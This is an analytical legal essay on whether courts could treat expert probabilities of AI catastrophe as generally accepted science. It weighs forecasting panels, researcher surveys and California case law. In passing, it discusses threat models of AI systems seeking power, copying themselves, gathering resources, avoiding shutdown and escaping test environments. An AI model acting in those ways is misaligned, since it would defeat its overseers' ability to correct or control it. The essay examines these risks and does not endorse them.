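A lawyer who tells a jury that "experts say 10 percent" would be quoting the figure in the bottom right corner of this table, but the same experts say 2 percent if AI progresses slowly. A probability stated without its conditions is incomplete rather than wrong, and nobody can sensibly accept or reject it. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, since killing a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

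Experts and superforecasters agree more on smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, although in 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction.

The tournament, the accuracy check and the panel are all projects of one institute. A witness might cite them as three separate sources, but a judge who remembers *Williams*, where about ten rulings all went back to one, would count them as one. The institute does work much more openly than the New York medical examiner's office did. A peer-reviewed journal published the tournament's main results. According to comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised its report after a critic showed that it had presented the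 answers to one panel question misleadingly. Outsiders can check how the institute counts opinions but not whether the opinions are true, and *Wakefield* depended on outsiders being able to do something much closer to checking the truth.

### Eight weeks of argument

Disagreement mostly persisted in the 2022 tournament, even after informed participants heard each other's reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they ran less risk of an embarrassing correction. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

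The tournament covered many subjects, so participants may have had too little time for AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The skeptical side had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried side had eleven experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks, both sides read, wrote, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

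The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap. The skeptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance, and Karger said in the interview that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1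 percent to 1 percent.

The two sides disagreed about how to reason about the future. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried side started from the record of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to accept the conclusion of a long argument. Alignment researchers and company engineers could give both sides more facts for years without settling which starting point is right.

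The study offers some evidence that the two sides belong to one community. They gave almost identical chances, 90 and 88 percent, that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics said 30 percent and the worried group said 40. Much of their disagreement is about timing. It outlasted the study's eight weeks, but scientists in a single field often disagree for longer than that. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from their answers how divided everyone in between is.

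But a scientific community usually shares some idea of what evidence would settle a dispute, and these two groups mostly lacked one for the probability of extinction. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technology and AI systems seen grabbing power. On extinction probabilities, they look to me like two groups with different standards of proof rather than one field with a disagreement. Under *Reed*, a party can't pick the friendlier group and call it the field. If both groups count, neither the 20 percent estimate nor the 0.12 percent estimate is generally accepted.

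Researchers who study these forecasts don't claim more than this. In the interview Karger said, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". An opponent could quote that sentence to the judge as their whole argument.

### Who the risk scholars are

"Risk scholar" covers at least four kinds of people, and they don't all read the same journals.

Existential risk researchers, many of them philosophers, study threats to humanity's whole future. Safety engineers work out how aircraft, reactors and chemical plants fail. Risk analysts develop ways to estimate and compare dangers for regulators and insurers. Security policy scholars study how states and institutions behave under threat.

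Forecasters and risk scholars both break a disaster into steps, but they fill in the steps very differently. A safety engineer may draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that together produce an accident, and use test data to estimate how often each component fails. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar describe an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that looks similar for AI. Each step in his analysis assumes that the earlier ones have happened, and the analysis covers the period to 2070.

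- People can build capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at a price worth paying: 65 percent.
- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent.
- It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than ones that do but look attractive anyway: 40 percent.
- Some of those in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion: 65 percent.

Multiplied together, these give about 14 percent. Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe, which needs further steps, was 5 percent.

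The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are one thoughtful person's judgments. If every input were 15 percentage points lower, the answer would be 4 percent, and if every input were 15 points higher, it would be 33 percent. An engineer with data on ten thousand valves would have much more reliable inputs but would present the calculation in the same format, so a jury might well not notice the difference. The warning in *Kelly* about a "misleading aura of certainty" was meant for this sort of problem.

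Another common approach is the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT researchers used it for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 people, including professors, government officials, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing new was done.

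That is far above any figure in the forecasting panel's table, but the MIT group defined "catastrophic" differently. Its definition included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or harm to something intangible, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Even so, the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would mean an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks surely overlap, which makes the total much lower, but the forecasting panel's answers imply only about a 15 percent chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Intangible harms may explain part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from who was on each panel and how the questions were asked.

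### Accepting something without a shared method

The lack of a common method among risk scholars doesn't by itself rule out general acceptance in their field, even though general acceptance is about methods. Doctors use many methods and still accept plenty, and the Illinois court in *Simons* treated two professions with different training as accepting the same risk-scoring tools.

People from different disciplines can accept the same principle, each by their own reasoning. A safety engineer, an insurer's risk analyst and a security scholar could all agree that nobody should rely on an untested shutdown procedure. This kind of agreement may be enough for the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

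To accept a method of producing extinction probabilities, people need a shared test of whether the method works. An engineer who asks for failure data will never be satisfied by a philosopher's chain of judgments, but might still find it useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. A careful witness would present that only as acceptance of a way of thinking.

Some scholars avoid the problem by taking the probability as given. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Klaus Prettner and Jakub Growiec ask how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to reduce the risk, and conclude that even a low probability justifies heavy spending on safety. This might matter to a legislature deciding what to do about the risk, but a court that wants to know whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent can't get the answer from a model that assumes a probability.

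### A policy-expert sample

Security policy scholars are the hardest of these groups to find and count, because no conference or license defines them. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes how researchers worked around this problem in a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American membership organization and think tank. The council collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026.

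The council emailed its own individual and corporate members and members of a network of foreign policy institutes it had set up. The authors say the sample isn't statistically representative. Of the 232 people who described their work, 28 percent named international relations or security as their main field and 17 percent named AI or computer science research. About 84 percent were based in North America. When respondents rated their own expertise, 39 percent gave themselves a 4 or 5 out of 5 for knowledge of AI's technical development, compared with 73 percent for international relations.

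The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, covers how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, how well countries will coordinate their rules, what events might change this, and whether AI in military systems makes war between great powers more likely. It has no question on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest it comes to loss of control is a question in which respondents rank sources of military escalation, including autonomous weapons that act without enough human control.

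This survey bears on whether institutions would cope with AI, a step in the possibility claim that computer scientists can't judge, but it isn't evidence for or against any probability of extinction. More than 80 percent of respondents expected poorly coordinated rules, and only 5 percent thought that domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with AI (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). This is about as close to general acceptance as anything in the literature on AI's dangers, though expecting institutions to lag behind is a weaker claim than expecting them to fail to stop a catastrophe.

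The same respondents split on how many actors will build advanced AI. About 46 percent expected it to stay with two or three and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens, with few in between. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those 65 or older. The older group made up 41 percent of the respondents who gave their age, so a younger mailing list might have produced the opposite majority. When an organization's members are used to represent a field, its membership committee has in effect decided who belongs to that field, for reasons unrelated to the question in court.

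### Giving each part to its own field

None of the four groups can judge the whole claim. A court could therefore give each of the claim's five parts to the people trained to judge that part, as courts did with the two halves of a DNA match, and require acceptance of all five.

| Part of the claim | Machine learning researchers | Alignment researchers | Forecasters | Risk scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
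| (a) Behavior | Yes | Yes | No | Safety engineers, on how serious a failure is |
| (b) Control | Yes, if they know the research | Yes, alongside informed outsiders | No | Safety engineers, on what counts as a reliable control |
| (c) Possibility | Technical steps | Technical steps | No | Security scholars and safety engineers, on how people and institutions respond |
| (d) Number | No | No | Best placed, but their record doesn't reach this far | Only where failure data exist |
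| (e) Method | Only those who study prediction | Only those who study prediction | Only those who also do research on forecasting | Risk analysts who study expert judgment |

The entry for forecasters under (e) is strict because a person can be very good at forecasting without knowing whether panels of forecasters are reliable on unprecedented events, just as a voiceprint examiner could match voices without knowing how often the method is wrong. The scientists on that question are people like Karger and Tetlock, together with statisticians and psychologists who study judgment and have no stake in the institute's tournaments.

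This arrangement is useful because it prevents a famous computer scientist from lending authority to a probability estimate and a superforecaster from dismissing evidence about how neural networks behave. It also makes clear whom the party offering the testimony should ask about each question.

Justice Wainer Apter's objection in *Nieves*, that each added field gets a veto, is stronger when the claim has five parts. A court can limit this problem by requiring acceptance only for the parts the witness relies on. A witness who testifies that current systems have escaped their test environments, and that there is no reliable way to control stronger ones, relies only on (a) and (b). That testimony doesn't depend on forecasters, so their disagreement about extinction shouldn't defeat it.

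A harder problem is that findings from different fields may not fit together. Machine learning researchers might accept that a certain kind of system, trained in a certain way, would resist being shut down. Security scholars might accept that governments would respond too slowly if such a system escaped. These findings support a single argument only if both groups have in mind the same system, with the same abilities, at the same date. Under *Williams*, outsiders would probably have to scrutinize the combined argument too. Safety engineers are probably the best candidates, since they already trace accidents through machines, operators and managers, but they would need to learn a good deal about AI first. A party that plans to present the whole argument should write one description of the system and its circumstances, give it to every field, and ask each what would have to be true for its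 own step to fail.

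## Step three: measuring acceptance with surveys

In *Reed*, the defense relied on a crude kind of survey, a 42-to-0 vote against voiceprints at a meeting of the Acoustical Society. Before relying on it, a judge would want to know how many members had stayed away, which ones had attended, what motion they voted on, and how much research had appeared since. For a survey of AI researchers, a judge would likewise want to know whom the organizers invited, who answered, exactly what the organizers asked, and when.

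In *Kelly*, the court doubted that any single witness could speak for a scientific community, which hurt the prosecution. A survey of a few thousand researchers comes much closer to representing one. But no court is known to have weighed a survey of AI researchers on catastrophe, so the tests below are inferences from how judges have treated other evidence of acceptance.

### The 2023 survey of conference authors

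The most quoted figure, a 5 percent chance of extinction, comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Everyone answered the survey between October 5 and 24, 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, so a lawyer who checks only the publication date could mistake the answers for recent ones.

Katja Grace's organization, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the past year at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). It offered respondents $50, sent many reminders, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part, and 95 percent of them finished the survey.

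Near the start of the survey, respondents divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Near the end, each got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues varied the wording to see how much it affected the answers.

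| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, assuming machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

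The third row can't be right if the second is, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who got the third question just happened to be more worried, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, so a lawyer who quotes the 10 percent figure is partly quoting an effect of the question's wording.

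The choice of average matters too. For the second row, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The mean for the first row was only 9 percent, although respondents were told to assume that AI would surpass them at everything, which should have raised their estimates. Perhaps the estimates were lower because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. The same survey can be cited for 5, 9, 10 or 16 percent, so anyone citing it should say which question and which average the number comes from.

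Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. An expert who says AI benefits humanity may therefore still accept the claim that it could cause a catastrophe, and cross-examination should establish whether they do.

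### The questions that got less attention

Other parts of the survey come closer to what a court needs because they concern an argument rather than a number. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Most called this a very important problem (41 percent) or one of the most important in the field (13 percent), and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers give the control claim modest support from a broad sample.

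The opponent can also use the survey. Respondents rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which is the trait a witness most needs to support the possibility claim. On another question, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Those concerns are presumably mostly the public's, but the question wasn't limited to them.

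No respondent was asked whether a researcher's guess is a reliable way to find the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues write that such judgments are difficult and that "there are no established methods of making them well", which opponents of the method claim can cite.

They also found that the forecasts were unstable. One group estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the difference of almost 70 years is hard to explain except by how the questions were asked. Evidently, researchers who know the technology well can still give poor answers about its timetable.

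### What has changed since October 2023

Some of the respondents' expectations are already out of date. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a long-standing mathematical problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and *Le Monde* ran a headline quoting a researcher who said the company had "annihilated" their field, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

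The alarming estimates that Klainerman lists from autumn 2026 don't show that researchers' estimates of the danger have risen overall. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three people were not sampled from a list of researchers, and estimates like theirs make news because they are high. The estimates also have different deadlines and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

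Earlier surveys give some reason to expect less movement. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected arrival of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Over that same year, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Researchers seem able to change their minds a great deal about when powerful AI will arrive without changing them much about whether it will be a disaster. A newer survey would be needed to show whether that held through 2026.

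AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in the organization's *FAQ* on its methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper dated November 16, still uses the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its benchmark for what researchers think. Its new data are the answers of 241 language models to the same question. These answers don't help a court, because language models don't belong to a scientific community and their training text presumably contains people's earlier answers.

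In late 2026, the best-known survey of the field was three years old. A judge deciding whether a method is generally accepted needs to know what the field accepts now, and a party relying on the 2023 figures can expect the other side to point out how much has happened since.

### An open question about worry

University College London's survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, seems at first to refute the 2023 one. They collected answers from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and published their analysis in March 2026. They invited a broader group than AI Impacts did, made up of people who had written papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a preprint server where people can post papers without waiting for a journal. About 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and a quarter were based in the United States. The survey was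 only in English, and respondents were not paid.

Three percent of respondents, answering in their own words, named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety.

The two surveys measured different things, though, because an open question measures what comes to mind first, while a direct question about extinction measures what people think once the idea is raised. Suppose we asked a hundred anesthetists what worried them most about their work. Many might say tiredness or staff shortages, and probably few would mention patients dying from the anesthetic. But if we asked whether an anesthetic can kill a patient, all hundred would say yes.

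Unprompted answers have an advantage, because nobody has suggested the danger to the respondent. If 30 percent had named extinction, that would have been strong evidence of concern. Finding only 3 percent is much weaker evidence that respondents were unconcerned. The researchers also had to sort the answers into categories, and they could plausibly have put a worry about superintelligent machines under either existential risk or "alignment and control", which accounted for another 4 percent.

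The surveys' results are more similar than their publicity suggests. When Grace and colleagues showed respondents eleven worrying scenarios, 86 percent thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the largest share for any scenario. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh by extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the top harms that O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents picked from a list. Both samples seem to think that ordinary harms deserve more attention than extinction. Grace and colleagues' 2023 sample also thought, when asked, that extinction was possible, but O'Donovan and colleagues' open question could not show whether their respondents thought so too.

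Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists that used a third wording and got a different result. It asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of a target population of 6,323, 327 people answered, and 36 percent of them agreed while 64 percent disagreed. The question is nearly the possibility claim, put as a yes-or-no statement. An opponent should cite this result before the 3 percent figure, as long as they also mention the survey's date and its response rate of about 5 percent.

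### Support for slowing down

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 7, 2026), Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. A lawyer would want to cite that majority, but a headline percentage has no evidential value without the questionnaire, the invitation list and the number of people who declined. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies, and many researchers would answer very differently if asked about each one separately.

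Comparing that majority with the 2023 survey is risky. In that survey, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over five years would make people most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. That question offered no option to stop and asked about optimism rather than policy, so the large increase from 35 percent to more than half may not reflect a change in opinion.

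The bigger problem is that supporting a policy is different from thinking extinction is likely. Someone can want to slow AI down because of jobs, fake videos or automated hacking, and still think extinction is absurd. Someone else can put the chance of extinction at 20 percent and oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

In the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote of "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. That comes fairly close to the control claim, but they put no number on the risk. The petition is good evidence that a sizable group inside the companies takes loss of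 control seriously. But it counts only the people who agreed, and doesn't show how many colleagues read the text and decided not to sign.

### Who stayed silent

The most common objection to the 2023 survey is that 85 percent of the people invited didn't answer. A reader named lilly, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

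The survey's result depends heavily on how the 85 percent who didn't respond would have answered. On the plainest question about extinction, 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. The true share in the field would be 7 percent if no nonrespondents would have done so, and 92 percent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but if nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least 10 percent, the share would be 27 percent.

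AI Impacts has several replies. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and of the pages they could see, only the third mentioned extinction. Nearly everyone who started continued, which we would not expect if the questions annoyed unworried researchers. AI Impacts found only one group that was both less likely to respond and gave higher extinction estimates, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia. If they had responded at the normal rate, the results would have been more alarming.

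The best reply to the worry that fear of AI led people to take the survey comes from a question about how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. AI Impacts then looked only at respondents who had thought about it little or very little, and their median extinction estimate was the same 5 percent. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have responded out of fear.

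People who had hardly ever thought about the question gave the same answer as everyone else, which rebuts the charge that worried activists produced the median. But it also makes the survey harder to use in court. Respondents could qualify for this group by answering "I can't remember thinking about this." A court should treat such people as having no opinion, as it should the respondents in Field's survey who were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

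Non-response is a worse problem for O'Donovan and colleagues, who report a response rate of 7.6 percent. That matches the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey (7,595). Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers 4,260, or about 4 percent of those invited. The researchers sent two reminders but offered no payment, and AI Impacts points out that the paper doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias.

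In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences when inviting researchers. Mitchell had ignored an invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior people would too, leaving junior researchers to respond. Grace and colleagues found, reassuringly, that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The missing conferences matter if the field chosen in step two includes people who study AI's effects on society, but not if it consists of people who can judge whether an AI system could escape control.

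Both surveys fell somewhat short on that test because they sampled AI researchers in general, rather than only the people who study the behavior or control of advanced AI and their informed critics.

### Framing, money and the size of a small number

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom. He objected particularly to questions that told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. This is a good criticism of the first row of the table, but the other three questions contained no such assumption, and their respondents were more likely to give at least 10 percent.

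Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without describing how extinction would happen. This complaint should worry a lawyer more than the other one, because an expert witness has to defend one specific argument, and a respondent who writes "5 percent" may have in mind a rogue system, an engineered virus, or nothing in particular. AI Impacts itself concedes that it is unclear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of their estimates.

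Grace answered the general complaint about framing by saying that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. These questions also weaken O'Donovan and colleagues' criticism that the survey left no room for other kinds of concern, since 1,345 people rated the eleven scenarios and could add their own.

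A judge who has read *Williams* will take objections to the survey's sponsorship seriously. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and Scientific American linked AI Impacts' funding to the effective altruism movement. Grace replied that money for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the budget, about $100,000 by Grace's account, went to paying respondents. It would be odd to spend that much on reducing bias in order to introduce it somewhere else.

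I wouldn't expect a researcher's account of their own motives to satisfy a judge, but Grace and colleagues have provided better evidence by publishing their questions and anonymized answers, so a hostile statistician can redo the analysis. The New York medical examiner's office never gave critics of its DNA software that chance. O'Donovan and colleagues weren't neutral either. They write that AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and they criticized the 2023 survey before presenting their own. To their credit, they reported that researchers and the public mostly agreed on risks, although they had expected the two groups' opinions to differ markedly. A court benefits from having two teams with opposite leanings criticize each other's methods, but a survey they ran together would be more useful.

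The last objection concerns how people handle very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. According to Grace and colleagues, the participants were college graduates with no special expertise, and the question was about AI.

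If AI researchers behave the same way, the 5 percent figure may be little more than a way of writing "unlikely" as a percentage. AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting this. Someone who means one in a million would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or far more, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny probability. AI researchers are also better with numbers than the average graduate, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. As far as Grace knows, the effect has been found only once.

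These are decent arguments against a factor of 750,000, but they don't rule out a factor of ten, which would still turn 5 percent into half a percent and make a great difference to a jury. The experiment is cheap to repeat with AI researchers. Half would answer in a percentage box and half in a "1 in X" box. A party that wants to rely on an extinction probability would be wise to pay for this before the other side does.

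### How much the audience matters

A survey at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026 is an example of respondents choosing themselves. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and 89 people answered both before and after the event.

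Part of the gap between the audience's starting median of 40 to 60 percent and the researchers' 5 percent may come from the wording. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without interference. They also had people choose a range instead of writing a number. They counted the lowest range, "under 5 percent", as 2.5 percent, so someone who thought the chance was one in a million would have been counted as saying one in forty.

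They also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two earlier polls had used the same sentence, so the wording can't explain the difference in results. In those polls, 70 percent of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. At the book talk, 93 percent agreed before the event began. Two years of AI progress may have had some effect, but the book's title probably had more, by attracting people who already agreed.

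Choosing only the knowledgeable people in that room wouldn't have helped. People's initial estimates weren't significantly related to how much they had heard about the subject, so the self-described experts started out about as worried as the newcomers. After an hour of talk and questions, the median estimate rose to the 60 to 80 percent range. Among those who had heard only a little beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

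Kestin and Soares acknowledge all this and list self-selection and social pressure among their limitations. The event is still a warning for lawyers, because anyone who wanted a sample with a median of 70 percent could get one by asking the right audience, at the right moment, a question that sounds almost identical to AI Impacts' question. Samples from workshops, mailing lists and open letters have the same weakness, though it is usually less obvious.

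### A checklist for lawyers and judges

None of these surveys would meet every criterion listed below, mostly because nobody asked researchers how reliable a method is. A survey designed for a court could fix that at modest cost. It would randomly sample researchers from the field chosen in step two, ask them about the exact claim, including its mechanism and date, and let them answer that they had never considered it.

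1. Compare the invitation list with the field chosen in step two. If people volunteered or came to an event, the survey can't show what the field accepts.
2. Get the number invited, the number who started, the number who finished and the number analyzed, and work out the response rate yourself.
3. Calculate what the result would be if the people who didn't answer were half as likely to agree.
4. Read the invitation. If it mentioned the danger, worried people had more reason to reply.
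5. Read the question as respondents saw it, including its assumptions, the answer format and whatever came before it.
6. Look for a second wording of the same question. If the answers differ a lot, report both.
7. Check whether the harm and the date match the claim in the case. "Extinction or similar disempowerment" is not the same claim as mass death by 2040.
8. Decide what the answers measure: what worries people most, how likely they think something is, what policy they support, or whether they trust a method. Only the last is direct evidence that the field accepts a method.
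9. Find out how many respondents had thought about the subject before, and whether they could say that they had no opinion.
10. Check when people answered, not when the paper appeared, and list what has happened in AI since.
11. Ask who paid, what the designers already believed, and whether outsiders can get the data.
12. Ask for the median, the mean and the full range of answers, because a single average can hide a field that is deeply divided.

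## Step four: reading a wide spread of answers

A survey can pass every check on that list and still return answers that range from zero to near certainty. The judge then has to decide whether such answers amount to general acceptance of anything. California's courts have often discussed how much disagreement the test allows, but mostly for techniques that scientists either trusted or didn't. Probability estimates are harder to sort into acceptance and rejection.

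### How general is general?

In *People v. Shirley* (1982), a witness had been hypnotized to restore her memory, and the prosecution had not shown that scientists accepted this use of hypnosis. That alone would normally have kept her testimony out, but the California Supreme Court also read the scientific literature itself to give other courts guidance. The main advocate of the practice was Martin Reiser, a police psychologist who believed that memory records everything like a videotape and that hypnosis can play the tape back. But memory researchers had been finding since the 1930s that people rebuild a memory when they recall it, and often change it without noticing.

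The court said that the party offering a technique must show a scientific consensus behind it. It did not try to count the two sides, but said a judge may find no consensus if scientists "significant either in number or expertise" publicly oppose the technique as unreliable. Because either is enough, opposition from a few leading scientists can keep a technique out.

Two years later, in *People v. Guerra*, the court said that a technique can pass without unanimous support if a "clear majority" of the field accepts it. These two statements conflict if most of a field accepts something that its most distinguished members reject. Prosecutors pointed this out in *People v. Leahy* (1994), the case about the roadside eye test. The Supreme Court of California replied that its decisions were consistent, and defined general acceptance as "a consensus drawn from a typical cross-section of the relevant,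 qualified scientific community". Trial judges must weigh the quality of the support and opposition as well as the quantity, so they should give little weight to a majority made up of barely qualified people.

The court did not say how large a clear majority has to be. The state's attorney general had complained that it was unclear whether the test required a simple majority, a consensus or only a significant minority. The attorney general proposed that acceptance by well-credentialed scientists outside the testing laboratory should be enough, and asked the court to exempt "probability estimates" from the Kelly rule. The court said that *Leahy* was the wrong case for such changes, and five years later, in *Soto*, it asked whether population geneticists accepted the product rule. A California lawyer should therefore assume that a method of producing probabilities also has to pass the test,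 and that passing requires acceptance by well over half of a qualified group and no serious body of opponents.

The two cases also differ in what the published literature could establish. In *Shirley*, it was enough to show that there was no consensus. In *Leahy*, the prosecution asked the court to conclude from published studies and other states' rulings that scientists accepted the eye test. The court refused because there was substantial authority on the other side, and it sent the case back for a hearing. So published articles can be enough to keep a disputed technique out of evidence, but a party that wants to get one admitted should expect to call witnesses.

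A field can also settle a dispute later. In 1985 the court was reluctant to decide from the literature alone whether scientists accepted electrophoresis, a way of typing blood. In *People v. Reilly* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had proved general acceptance of the technique for dried bloodstains.

### Cheng's consensus rule and Vickers's threshold

Scholars outside the courts have tried to define more precisely when a field believes something. Judges and jurors are supposed to evaluate experts who know more than they do. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, says he thinks they can't do this, but that they can find out what a scientific community believes. Under his proposed rule of evidence, jurors would have to treat a specialized fact as established if the relevant community believes it.

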